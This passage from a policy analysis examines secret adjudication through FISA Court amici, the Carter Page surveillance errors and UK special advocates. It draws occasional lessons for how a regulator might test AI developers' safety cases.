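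When the case returned to the FISA Court, Donohue submitted a chart of released opinions to show that the court was becoming more open. Judge Collyer drew the opposite conclusion from it because the court had released almost nothing in its first 30 years, and she rejected the claim in 2020. Anyone can read her reasoning and disagree with it. Congress and the press could not do that in the years when the court approved mass collection in secret.

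### Two rulings on "facilities"

Patel and Koreh knew of no amicus in a case about the surveillance of a particular person or group. Two opinions the government later released show that the court sometimes appoints one in such cases. To monitor someone under the original part of FISA, the government must show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" it wants to monitor, such as a telephone number or an email account. Newer surveillance techniques can make it hard to say what the facility is.

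In the earlier case, the court paired David Kris with the technologist Ben Johnson to help Judge Collyer test the government's position. She still granted the application, adopting a new interpretation of "facilities" in March 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

In the later case, the FBI wanted to use a classified technique, and the court appointed an amicus to address the new legal issues. This time the court refused the application, holding in January 2025 that the government had not shown probable cause for each facility. Outright refusals are rare, but ODNI (2025) did not describe what the amicus had argued when it announced the release of the redacted opinion. Crediting the amicus with the refusal would therefore be a guess, since the judge may have found the application weak from the start.

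### The 2026 ruling that the government has not published

On 17 March 2026 the court approved the Section 702 programme for another year, but the judge objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to sort the data. The New York Times reported that the judge considered some uses of these tools to be searches for Americans, which are subject to stricter rules. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reported that the government had until 16 April to appeal or fix the problems.

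The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that in August 2024 Justice Department overseers learned of an earlier FBI filtering tool that let staff search for Americans without recording a reason or getting approval. Nobody counted or audited these searches, so the FBI's official total for 2024 is too low.

The court discussed this tool in its March 2025 opinion. For that review, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) appointed Jeffress and W. Kirby Mayo as amici four days after the government filed its request. The overseers had found the tool five months before the appointments. ODNI explains that the court wanted the amici's help with how certain legal interpretations in a separate counternarcotics request would affect the new procedures, not with the tool.

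It is unclear whether amici took part in the 2026 review. Since 2024 the court has had to appoint one for a Section 702 review or make a finding that excuses it from doing so, but neither Nextgov/FCW nor *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) mentions one. The court's annual report for 2026 must name any who served. The opinion would probably settle this, but the government has not released it. Baratta reports that the 180-day legal deadline for publishing it passed on 13 September. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November. By then the statute behind Section 702 had lapsed, and EPIC described the court's order as the only legal document allowing the programme to continue.

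This weakens Patel and Koreh's case for amici. The benefit of published reasons depends on the government publishing them, and amici cannot force it to.

### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page was a foreign-policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI suspected that he was a Russian agent and asked the FISA Court for permission to monitor his communications. A different judge approved each of the four applications, one initial and three renewals, after hearing only the government, as Chin recounts. Each application raised the usual question of whether the facts added up to probable cause. Because none raised a new legal question, the 2015 Act did not call for an amicus.

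In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported many "basic and fundamental errors" in the four applications to surveil Carter Page, including inaccurate statements and the omission of information that would have helped him. Some of the FBI's claims came from a dossier by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose work Democrats had funded. The Inspector General did not find evidence that political bias had driven the investigation. The department later conceded that at least two of the four orders, the last two renewals, were invalid because the evidence did not establish probable cause.

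Judge Collyer wrote that the FBI's conduct was "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor". FBI staff had made statements that contradicted information they held, and had withheld facts that hurt their case. They had also misled the Justice Department lawyers who presented the applications, so those lawyers could not correct the record by being candid themselves.

Chin thinks these errors would probably never have come to light without the political uproar over the Russia investigation. Most people the FBI monitors under FISA have no allies in Congress to demand an inquiry.

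### Errors in other applications

The Page findings led to a wider check. The FBI already had a system for preventing such mistakes, the Woods Procedures, which it introduced in 2001 after the Justice Department admitted in 2000 to significant errors in more than 75 applications. Staff must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement in an application. Patel and Koreh give the results of three reviews.

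| Reviewer | Applications checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector General, March 2020 | 29, all for surveillance of Americans | No supporting file for four; apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25, about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst |
| Justice Department, April 2020 | 30 from 2019 | Material errors or omissions in two |
| FBI, June 2020 | 14 of the Inspector General's 29 | 64 errors, one of them material |

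The results differ partly because the reviewers checked different things. The Inspector General checked whether each file contained a document supporting each statement. The FBI then searched its other records for the missing support and often found it. A missing document does not make a statement false, so the Inspector General's count probably overstates how much of what the judges read was wrong. But the FBI and the Justice Department were reviewing their own side's work, and both concluded that none of the errors they found undermined an order.

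Checking a Woods file can show that a statement lacks support, but not that the applicant left something out, because the file only contains support for facts in the application. This limitation matters more than the counts, since omissions were among the worst problems in the Page case. A reviewer needs the whole investigative file to find them.

### What Kris was able to do

After the Page report, the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would make its applications accurate. FBI Director Christopher Wray replied with 12 steps, including longer checklists and more training. On 10 January 2020 the court appointed Kris to help assess the plan. The court did this under its general power of appointment, which it can use even when there is no new legal question.

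Kris had run the Justice Department's National Security Division, and the choice drew immediate attacks. President Trump wrote that he had "zero credibility". Two Republican congressmen, Jim Jordan and Mark Meadows, complained that Kris had publicly defended the FBI's surveillance, including its applications to monitor Page. These attacks were partisan, but a challenger needs the trust of people who doubt the applicant. Patel and Koreh advise the court to choose amici more carefully.

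What Kris actually wrote was fairly tough on the FBI. In a brief filed five days after his appointment, he told the court that the plan pointed in the right direction but did not go far enough. He made three main proposals:

- The field agent running the investigation should sign the statement of facts, in place of a supervisor at headquarters in Washington who is further from the evidence.
- The government should tell the court about disciplinary reviews of staff who work on applications.
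- The Justice Department should check more applications for accuracy and completeness.

The government accepted only the first. In March, Judge Boasberg ordered field agents to attest that they had told their supervisors about anything that might cast doubt on an application. He also ordered the government to report misconduct, and barred staff under disciplinary review for FISA work from taking part in applications. He did not order more accuracy checks, only a report on the existing ones. Patel and Koreh found this surprising because the court relies heavily on the FBI's account of the facts.

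The court adopted most of what Kris proposed, a better result than most amici have had on points of law. He was not disputing earlier rulings, and the Inspector General had already shown that there were serious problems. But his job was to assess the FBI's plan, not to look for errors in other applications, and he could hardly have done that in five days.

### Would an amicus have caught the errors?

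If the court had appointed an amicus for the first Page application, the amicus would presumably have received what the judge received. A careful lawyer could then have asked who had paid for Steele's research and whether anyone had confirmed his claims. The Justice Department's lawyers would have had to ask the FBI, and a direct question is harder to evade than a general duty to be candid. Some of the problems might have come out this way.

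An amicus who read only the application could not have asked about facts it gave no hint of, or known that FBI records contradicted some of its statements. The Inspector General found the contradictions by comparing the applications with those records. Without them, an amicus would probably have exposed some weak reasoning but missed most of the false statements and omissions.

A challenger confined to legal questions generally can't catch factual errors, but permission to question the facts isn't enough either. Kris had a remit that covered accuracy and still could not check individual applications. A challenger also needs access to the applicant's underlying records and enough time to read them. A challenger in an AI review who read only the safety case would be no better placed than an amicus who read only the Page application.

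In the 2018 case, Justice Department overseers found many of the improper searches, and the amici argued about what the court should do in response. This division of labor worked reasonably well, although the overseers were on the applicant's side and, as Boasberg noted, checked only a small share of the searches.

### Proposals for finding bad facts

In 2020 both houses of Congress passed bills that would have brought amici into more cases about individuals. The House version, which passed 278 to 136, covered applications that raised exceptional concerns about Americans' freedom of speech or religion. The Senate version added investigations involving political candidates and their staff, so it would probably have covered Page. A separate bill would have given amici every document in the court's files, which would have solved the problem Jeffress had in 2015. It would not have exposed the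 errors about Page, because the evidence of those errors was in the FBI's files. The Justice Department opposed the Senate version, arguing that amici would see too much in both the court's and the FBI's files, and that foreign partners might then share less with the United States. None of these bills became law.

The permanent office that Chin proposes would instead audit applications after the court has approved them, so the audits would not delay surveillance. The auditors could spend weeks on a file that a judge has only days to review. If they chose applications at random, agents would have to prepare each one knowing it might be checked against their records. Unlike the Justice Department's reviewers, the auditors would not work for the applicant.

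Because audits begin after surveillance does, they would not have prevented the first order against Page, though a prompt one might have stopped some of the renewals. They would also be of little use unless the auditors could read the FBI's full investigative files, and the Justice Department has objected to giving outsiders that access. An AI regulator would have an advantage if it could make access to the developer's records a condition of the licence, and suspend the licence when an audit found that the developer had left something out.

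## UK special advocates: how they contest secret evidence

Special advocates in the United Kingdom have better access than Amy Jeffress had in the FISA Court. The government must give the advocate all the relevant material it holds, including documents that help the excluded person's case. If the government will not reveal something the judge thinks the excluded person should know, the judge can stop it from relying on that evidence. The advocate's main handicap is that they cannot ask the excluded person about the secret evidence.

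### From deportation to civil claims

The system grew out of *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the British government in the case of a man it wanted to deport on national-security grounds. The court accepted that judges might have to use confidential evidence, but held that a government could not escape their control simply by asserting that terrorism was involved. It pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer cross-examined the state's witnesses in the absence of the person concerned, who then received a summary of the evidence. Lord Phillips traced this history in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), a ruling by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

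In 1997 Parliament adopted a similar procedure for some immigration cases and created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) to hear them. After the September 2001 attacks, it extended the procedure to foreign terrorism suspects whom the government detained without trial. The House of Lords ruled against that detention power in 2004, and Parliament replaced it the next year with control orders, which could also apply to British citizens. An ordinary control order kept a suspect at home for 9 to 13 hours a day and restricted visitors and internet use. The government needed only reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in terrorism, but it also had to consider the order necessary to protect the public.

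*Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces the evidence that three special advocates gave to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2010. The committee's chairman said that about 21 types of case could by then involve secret evidence and special advocates.

Closed procedures were extended to ordinary civil claims later. In *Al Rawi* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not use a closed procedure in a claim for damages unless Parliament gave them the power. The government wanted judges to have that power. Ministers complained that they had to pay settlements to people who accused the intelligence agencies of serious wrongdoing, even when the accusations were false, because public interest immunity kept them from using the evidence their defence depended on. The Justice and Security Act 2013 made closed procedures available in civil cases in the higher courts.

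### One case from start to finish

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the first five years of the Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). His account shows how a typical case proceeds. Suppose the Home Secretary cancels a man's passport because of intelligence that he plans to join a terrorist group abroad, and the man asks the High Court to overturn the decision.

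The Home Secretary first asks the judge for a declaration that the case may use a closed material procedure. The judge can grant it only after finding that the government holds relevant material whose disclosure would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice". The government can base this application on only some of its secret documents. The judge decides later which of them must stay secret.

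The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a special advocate. The man's own lawyers may ask for a particular advocate, but officials often then run a "taint check" to see whether that advocate knows secrets from an earlier case that could slip out in conversation. The check can take weeks. The advocates told Ouseley that officials gave no reasons for their decisions and, as far as the advocates knew, had never reversed one.

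Until the government serves the secret material, a special advocate can talk freely to the person whose case it is and to their lawyers. The advocate can use this time to ask about the person's travels, contacts and finances, but neither of them knows yet which details will matter. Where two advocates act together, the government can serve the material on one and leave the other free to keep talking to the person, but the first cannot tell the second what the material contains.

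After a special advocate receives the secret evidence, the person barred from seeing it can still write to the advocate. The advocate may acknowledge the letter but needs the court's permission to say anything else. The government sees each proposed message and can object. In practice, the two sides often agree on routine messages without involving the judge, and a government team not working on the case can clear messages that contain nothing sensitive.

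The ban is most damaging when the secret evidence concerns something the client did. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) quotes an example from Martin Chamberlain, an experienced special advocate who later became a High Court judge. If the state alleges that his client met a terrorist at a certain time, Chamberlain cannot ask whether the client was there, so neither he nor the court will learn of an alibi or an innocent reason for the meeting.

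Asking for permission also causes problems. Thomas de la Mare, one of the advocates who spoke to the parliamentary committee, said that a letter about the timetable could be out of date by the time officials cleared it. A letter about tactics was worse, because he would have to show his advice to the party he was opposing. Other countries, including Canada, have looser rules.

### The contest over disclosure

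A special advocate first tries to win the disclosure of evidence that need not be secret, then tests whatever stays secret. To seek disclosure, the advocate goes through the closed documents and lists the passages that the man should see, with reasons. The government answers the list point by point. The two sides' lawyers then meet, and the government's lawyers consult the intelligence agencies and report back on what they will concede. The advocate never argues with the agencies directly. According to Ouseley, the two sides agree on much of the list, and the judge rules on the rest.

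The advocates described two main techniques to the committee. One is to show that the supposed secret is already public, for instance because prosecutors used it in a related trial abroad. The other is to ask for a gist, a summary of the allegation that leaves out the sensitive detail. If an informant saw a man at a particular house one evening, disclosing the full report might identify the informant. A gist might say only that the man met a named extremist that month, which would at least give him something to answer. But a gist can be so vague that the man learns nothing from it.

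The judge must let the government withhold anything whose disclosure would damage national security, unless withholding it would breach the man's right to a fair trial. If the judge refuses permission to withhold a document, the government can still keep it secret, but it loses the right to rely on the document. If the document would have helped the man, the judge can order the government to drop a point or make a concession. Ouseley found no civil case in which the government had withheld material after a judge refused permission.

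Helen Mountfield, another advocate who gave evidence in 2010, said that special advocates could not really contest the claim that disclosure would damage national security, because they had no access to expertise. She also said that the government dealt with evidence by class, arguing that revealing a certain kind of interception was always harmful, and that nobody asked whether revealing the particular document would do harm. Ouseley disagreed, at least about civil cases. He had read closed judgments that outside critics cannot see, and he found that the disclosure process examined each piece of evidence separately. Even so, a judge who examines each document separately can still accept the same explanation from the agencies every time.

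### The closed hearing and the two judgments

At the trial the judge hears as much as possible in open court, then excludes the man, his lawyers and the public for the closed part. The advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses and make legal arguments. In a 2008 judgment that the House of Lords later quoted, Ouseley, then still a judge, wrote that the advocate can usually test whether the evidence is reliable and consistent, suggest innocent explanations, and argue about how strong the case is overall. But the advocate cannot supply facts that contradict it without the man's help.

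The closed evidence also affects the open hearing. If the man gives evidence in person, the government's lawyers can question him knowing what is in secret documents he has never seen. He might contradict one of those documents by mistake and have no chance to explain. In the open judgments that Ouseley reviewed, no claimant gave oral evidence. Not testifying may be sensible, but it means the judge never hears the man answer questions.

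The judge then writes two judgments. The open one contains as much of the reasoning as national security permits, and the closed one goes only to the government side and the special advocate. The intelligence agencies check the open judgment before its release, and the government has five days to ask for changes. The rules give the advocate no equivalent right, but the advocate can argue that parts of the closed judgment belong in the open one, and judges do consider this. If the man loses, the advocate also needs the court's permission to tell him that he has grounds for an appeal, and the court does not always give it.

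In XH, a case about a cancelled passport, the claimant received more information about the reasons for the cancellation while the case was under way. He continued with the case and lost, and the court ordered him to pay the government's costs.

### The minimum that the government must disclose

The control-order cases raised the question of how much a person must know before a special advocate can help him. Three men, known in court as AF, AN and AE, had each received few details of the case against him. In 2008 their trial judges disagreed about whether this was fair.

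| Person | What the government told him | The trial judge's view |
|---|---|---|
| AF, a British and Libyan citizen | He had links with Islamist extremists. He showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. | The advocates had done all they reasonably could without his instructions, but to no effect. The government had to disclose more or lose the order. |
| AN, a British citizen | He had connections with extremists and was involved in planning attacks and helping others to join in terrorism abroad. | The government had to tell him the gist of the main grounds for suspicion or stop relying on them. |
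| AE, an Iraqi citizen | He had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain. | The process was fair as a whole, given the advocate's work in the closed hearing. |

The Court of Appeal held by a majority that there was no fixed minimum of disclosure, and that even the little AF had learned could be enough. Lord Justice Sedley dissented, calling it "seductively easy" for a judge to conclude that a case has no answer after hearing only one side. He wrote that most practising lawyers have called a respectable witness whose evidence seemed conclusive, then watched ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination destroy it.

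In February 2009, shortly before the House of Lords heard the men's appeals, the Strasbourg court ruled on the earlier detention cases in *A and others v United Kingdom*. It held that a special advocate could not test the evidence "in any useful way" unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. The court gave the example of a detainee accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could offer an alibi even if the government kept its sources secret. But the hearing was unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and the decision depended on closed evidence.

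The UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* recounts how all nine judges followed this ruling in June 2009, in a decision lawyers call *AF (No 3)*. However strong the secret evidence is, a person under a control order must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions in reply, even if this means revealing something that damages national security. The government need not disclose the details or sources of its evidence if the allegation itself is specific enough. An AI regulator might similarly be able to publish the claims in a safety case and keep the details of the tests secret.

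Lord Phillips agreed with the rule but was not convinced that the old approach had produced many wrong results. He quoted Mr Justice Megarry's passage on open-and-shut cases but doubted that all of it applied, because reasonable suspicion is a low threshold and some secret evidence is overwhelming. He thought that courts with dedicated special advocates and experienced judges could have made exceptions where disclosure would change nothing, without much risk of injustice. But he accepted that a judge cannot always distinguish overwhelming evidence from a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up. He also thought that suspects and their families would resent unexplained sanctions.

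### What happened to the control orders

The House of Lords found that none of the three men had received enough information and sent each case back to its trial judge, according to the Law Gazette's *Closed material*. By February 2010 the government had abandoned two of the three orders, including AE's, and was still defending the third. De la Mare, one of AE's special advocates, told the committee that the Home Secretary had left the advocates to propose what should be disclosed. After they had gone through the evidence at length and made their arguments, the Home Secretary dropped the order.

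Other control orders also ended because the government revoked them or judges quashed them. Angus McCullough, one of AN's special advocates, knew of only one that had survived a challenge since the ruling.

The suspects still did not learn much more. De la Mare said that when a judge ruled that fairness required disclosure, the Home Secretary would withdraw the allegation instead. At most, the advocates could shrink the body of evidence, sometimes until the order collapsed. The person under the order saw none of this and might think nothing was happening. De la Mare expected the ruling to matter most in cases the government had built from many small pieces of intelligence, because each piece was an allegation it might have to disclose.

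The committee's chairman pointed out that either the two men were dangerous and now free of any control order, or the government might never have needed the orders. The outcome does not show which. *AF (No 3)* gave the special advocates real power over the government, but that power came as much from the disclosure rule as from their skill in argument.

The rule is also limited to cases where the state severely restricts someone, as with control orders, the measures that replaced them, and asset-freezing orders. In cases under the 2013 Act, courts have commonly held that it does not apply, because the claimant is the one who brings the case. The man with the cancelled passport could therefore lose his case without learning why.

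### How often courts use closed procedures

In the Act's first five years, to June 2018, courts received 54 applications for a declaration: 35 in England and Wales, 19 in Northern Ireland and none in Scotland. Judges granted nearly all of them. They never used their discretion to refuse a declaration when the legal conditions were met, and never revoked one. Ouseley took this as a sign that the government was bringing proper cases, and many of the applications were probably uncontested. But the test is also fairly easy to pass, since the government chooses which documents to show the judge at that stage.

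The number of applications roughly halved over the next couple of years and then rose again. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists 13 applications in the year to June 2025. Judges made 16 declarations, some of them on earlier applications, and again revoked none. They gave five closed and six open judgments on the substance of cases. Eleven of the 13 applications arose from attempts to bring people to Britain from Afghanistan, a use that few members of Parliament are likely to have foreseen in 2013.

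The figures in the annual reports leave out closed hearings under other laws, such as appeals to SIAC, so the total is higher than they suggest. Judges can also use their inherent powers to hear secret evidence in some cases, and the High Court has ruled that they may combine these with their powers under the 2013 Act, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*.

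The ministry's list also includes three challenges by companies to government orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers intervene in business deals. These are probably the nearest British cases to a dispute over an AI licence, but in them the government holds the secrets and the company is excluded, whereas in an AI review most of the secrets would belong to the company.

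Closed cases can be very slow. In January 2016 the police in Northern Ireland applied for a closed procedure in two linked claims for wrongful arrest. In June 2017 they asked for permission to withhold material, and they received a decision four years later. The claims were dismissed in 2025. This is an extreme example, but both the government and the special advocates told Ouseley that closed procedures make cases much longer. The government blamed excessive requests for disclosure, while the advocates thought that officials had little reason to hurry. An AI developer waiting to release a model would have an incentive to move quickly.

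### What the advocates achieve

Senior judges have mostly praised special advocates. Lord Phillips wrote of the "care and industry" that judges and advocates devoted to protecting people under control orders. In an earlier case, Baroness Hale observed that authorities in other countries, when pressed, had found they could disclose more than they first thought. The government argues mainly that closed procedures let it defend claims it would once have had to settle or concede. Ouseley agreed and added that closed procedures had also helped some claimants.

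Chamberlain's best example is a case that the government lost. He represented the Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group that challenged the government's decision to keep licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials have followed the proper procedures, and the group won in the Court of Appeal in 2019 because closed material supplied the evidence to rebut this. Chamberlain thought the group would probably have lost without the closed procedure. Its own lawyers could not see the closed material, so special advocates had to argue from it on the group's behalf. It is hard to say how much they added, because the judges might have noticed the same documents without them.

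The damages claims are even harder to judge, because the government settled nearly all of them. One settlement, with the Libyan Abdel Hakim Belhaj, included an apology. The government tended to settle after the judge had decided what it must disclose but before it disclosed anything. This timing suggests the advocates' work on disclosure put pressure on the government. But the terms are confidential, and Ouseley warned that a settlement does not prove the defence was weak.

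The advocates had little part in negotiations. When they asked to attend mediation, the government routinely objected that they might accidentally reveal secret evidence. The claimant's lawyers then had to decide whether an offer was fair without help from anyone on their side who had seen that evidence. Ouseley saw a risk of unfairness and recommended allowing advocates to attend and to tell the government's lawyers privately if they were overstating the strength of the secret case. He also recommended letting advocates add grounds of challenge that they find in the closed material, since the claimant's own lawyers cannot know about them.

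The advocates gave a less favourable account of disputes over disclosure. McCullough told the committee that courts give great weight to the agencies' views on national security, and that special advocates usually lose these arguments. De la Mare accepted that much of the material was plainly sensitive and not worth fighting over, but he thought that a substantial amount of borderline material could be disclosed and that the agencies sometimes exaggerated how sophisticated their adversaries were. In one case, a witness from the security service agreed that the service was institutionally cautious.

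This disagreement is difficult to settle from outside. The annual reports count applications and judgments but not the passages that advocates get disclosed, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Ouseley had the best view of the closed record, but he had also ruled on the system's fairness as a judge. In 2007 he held at trial that AF had received enough procedural protection, even though AF did not know the essence of the case against him. Two years later the House of Lords set a stricter standard. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) describes joint evidence to Ouseley's review from 33 special advocates, who were less satisfied than he was. Poor support later drove some of them to refuse new work.

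### Witnesses and experts

A special advocate has the formal power to call witnesses in the closed hearing. In 2010, when the committee asked whether this power had made any difference, McCullough answered with "a resounding no". He knew of no special advocate who had ever been able to use it. An ordinary witness would need to hear at least some of the secret evidence, and the advocate cannot simply ask the excluded person who might have seen what.

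In his review, Ouseley found one case in which special advocates had called experts. In that case, three claimants, K, A and B, sued over the British government's treatment of alleged intelligence sources in Afghanistan and lost. He knew of no closed hearing in which any other kind of witness had appeared for a claimant. The special advocates described the power to call evidence as largely illusory.

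Lawyers can argue without experts about whether an informant is reliable or a report contradicts itself, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's tests had revealed everything a model can do. An AI challenger who could not consult experts or run new tests would have to take many of the developer's technical claims on trust.

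## Why UK special advocates refused new appointments in 2024

On 15 April 2024, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments. Sixteen of them were King's Counsel, the senior rank of barrister, and the group included most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. They continued to act in cases they had already taken. Angus McCullough, who had acted in the control-order litigation and believes he is the longest-serving special advocate, explained the refusal on the UK Human Rights Blog. He accepted that closed procedures are always unfair to the excluded person, but complained that poor support for the advocates made the procedures more unfair than they had to be.

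Pay does not seem to have been the main issue. The rates had not changed since 2001, but McCullough mentioned this only in passing.

### A late review

The 2013 Act required an independent review that was supposed to catch such problems. Ministers had added it to reassure people who thought the bill unfair. The review was due as soon as practicable after June 2018, but ministers did not appoint Sir Duncan Ouseley to conduct it until February 2021. That June, all 33 special advocates then practising sent him joint evidence of serious flaws, many of them long-standing. Ouseley finished within a year of his appointment, but the Ministry of Justice did not publish his report until November 2022.

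Half of his 20 recommendations were about court rules, but he gave priority to the lack of resources for advocates, which he called a "significant multi-faceted defect". The government then took 18 months to reply. McCullough stopped accepting new cases in October 2023. A minister had said that a response would come by early 2024. When it had not arrived by mid-April, McCullough's colleagues also stopped accepting new cases.

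### What the advocates lacked

The Special Advocates' Support Office opened in 2006. Its staff carry secret papers between the government, the court and the safes in advocates' chambers, and handle much of the correspondence. They work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents the ministers and agencies that the advocates oppose.

The advocates told Ouseley that by October 2015 the staff shortage was bad enough to affect their professional standards. Support improved in 2016 but declined again at the end of 2017. The office had trouble hiring lawyers, partly because many candidates did not want to be vetted. Three successive Independent Reviewers of Terrorism Legislation heard about the problem. After June 2018 the office usually coped, but with little spare capacity. Ouseley found that the complaint had real substance because each remedy had come late and had not lasted.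 He treated the problem as a matter of equality between the two sides rather than convenience.

Conditions were worst in Northern Ireland. Advocates there had no secure office of their own and had to make appointments to read papers at remote government sites. The police and the Ministry of Defence provided some of the reading rooms, although they are often the defendants. Amy Jeffress had much the same problem at the FISA Court.

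Ministers had also promised more training. In the Act's first five years the training programme almost stopped, and new advocates learned on the job. A one-day course later ran three times, but the advocates said this only restored the training that had existed before the Act.

The missing database of closed judgments is harder to excuse. A secret ruling on what the government must disclose may help an advocate in a later case, but only if the advocate knows it exists. In October 2012 James Brokenshire, a Home Office minister, said a searchable database of summaries was nearly complete. Officials sent the support office a first version that November, and by mid-2013 they had agreed rules for using it. The government told Ouseley it does not know what happened next. Yet it published a factsheet in 2014 that described the database as if it were in use.

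The courts later set up a library of full closed judgments in London. When Ouseley examined it, he found paper copies in a secure area for judges, with no way to search them. No advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

Ouseley was not persuaded that all this had put the advocates at a real disadvantage. The government's lawyers had no working database either, and few of the judgments contained points of general use. He accepted that those lawyers might occasionally cite a case the advocate did not know, but thought the reverse could also happen. That seems a little generous to the government, whose legal department acts in case after case and can search its own files. Ouseley still wanted the database built "with speed".

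The advocates said that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocates to propose which parts to release. An advocate can discuss a harmless passage freely with the excluded person if it is released at the start, but needs clearance to ask about it if it is released months later. Clearance was slow, and even routine messages were not cleared within the 24-hour target that Brokenshire had set in 2012.

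The government replied that advocates were using these messages to try to get secret material disclosed, and that checking the messages took time. Ouseley could not decide who was at fault and recommended written guidance for both sides.

He was similarly cautious about delay, much of which he considered inevitable in closed cases. He was more concerned about Northern Ireland, where many claims are about events during the conflict and some claimants are elderly. He recommended looking at whether changes to the court rules could speed up these cases.

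### The government's answer

The government published its response on 29 May 2024, six weeks after the refusal. As the Law Gazette pointed out, Parliament dissolved for a general election the next day, so members had almost no chance to question ministers about it. The refusal may have sped up the response, but ministers had already promised one and faced an election deadline.

The government agreed with most of the recommendations, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024). Some of what followed appears in the minutes of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025), which writes the civil court rules for England and Wales.

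| Problem | The government's answer in May 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Support office | It was looking for premises for a Belfast branch. | It is unclear whether the branch has opened. |
| Training | It was working out what regular training would require. | It is unclear whether training has increased. |
| Past closed judgments | It would build one database of summaries and another of full judgments, for use only at the support office. | It is unclear whether either exists. |
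| Disclosure and messages | It would write the informal system for clearing messages into the rules and work on guidance. | A set of rule changes based on Ouseley's report took effect in September 2025. In October officials were still discussing the guidance. |
| Grounds of challenge that advocates find in secret material | It would propose a rule letting advocates put these forward. | The committee approved a rule in October 2025 and planned to bring it into force in April 2026. |
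| Delay in Northern Ireland | It would not change the court rules, because the cases are complex anyway. | A group of 32 linked claims, with applications for a closed procedure dating from 2016, was still running in June 2025. |

The cheap changes have progressed furthest, at least in public. Ouseley had wanted each annual report to list which support problems the government had solved and which remained. The Ministry of Justice's June 2026 report adopts his format for listing cases and confirms that the courts have enough security-cleared staff, but has no section on support for advocates. The reports are also late. Ouseley thought six months might be the longest delay the Act allowed, but the *Use of closed material procedure report* (2026) for the year to June 2024 came out more than 19 months after that year ended. The next one took just over 11 months.

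The government rejected four recommendations outright, including the one that would have let advocates attend settlement talks. It repeated its concern about accidental leaks and argued that these talks generally deal with open matters. This misses Ouseley's point that only one side in the talks knows how strong the secret evidence is. The government also insisted on a "taint check" before every appointment, although Ouseley had thought it need not be automatic.

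Ministers had not consulted the advocates about any of this. On 1 July almost every current special advocate wrote to the Attorney General in protest, as McCullough reported on the UK Human Rights Blog (2024). Those who had refused new work would continue to refuse it. All but one of the signatories said they would keep their positions under review.

### Whether the refusal held

It is unclear whether the refusal formally ended, and the July letter appears to be the group's last public statement on it. A new government took office days later. Its Attorney General, Richard Hermer, was a barrister with long experience of closed cases, and McCullough hoped he would look at the response again.

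Closed procedures continued despite the refusal. The year from June 2024 had slightly more applications than the yearly average for the Act's first five years, and judges granted nine of them within that year. Some advocates had not joined the refusal. At about the time of the government's response, a Guantanamo detainee known as Abu Faraj al-Libi nominated two special advocates for a claim against the British government and got both, according to Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*. The government also kept recruiting, appointing Emilie Pottle, who had been a barrister since 2008 but was apparently new to this role (Temple Garden Chambers, *Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General*, 2025).

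Some cases may still have been delayed. The annual figures do not record how long people waited for an advocate or whether they got the one they wanted.

### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

Al-Libi's case later led to a dispute over the use of secret files from another case, which had little to do with money. He alleges that British intelligence agencies sent questions for his interrogators to ask while the CIA was holding and torturing him. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had acted in a similar claim by Abu Zubaydah, which the government settled in July 2025. She still had secret files from that claim in her safe, although she had twice asked the support office to collect them. She used them to argue for wider disclosure in al-Libi's case. In December 2025 Mr Justice Chamberlain, the former special advocate, ruled in her favour.

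Lawyers at the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had already asked for the files and now pressed harder. In January they learned that Toney wanted to keep the files until the next hearing and might ask the judge for permission. Lawyers at MI6 and MI5 then discussed reporting her to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General.

On 20 January 2026, at 14.08, a government security officer emailed Toney to say that a team would collect the papers that day. At 14.31 she replied, asking for another time that week so that she could identify the right documents, and refusing to hand over her own notes. The team had already set out and did not see her reply. Some time after 15.00, staff at her chambers let the team in. The team took the files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One member of the team also worked in the legal team defending the government against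 al-Libi.

The government returned the papers after a court order on 6 February, and its most senior lawyer apologised for "a collective failure". Chamberlain found that the entry was not unlawful and that none of the defendants' lawyers had read the papers. He declined to find that the MI6 officers had an improper purpose. But he saw no basis for any suspicion of Toney and thought it "glaringly inappropriate" that the opposing team had taken part. He wrote that the support office should have resisted much more strongly. He put off deciding whether the court should do anything further until the government had produced a protocol for handling such papers.

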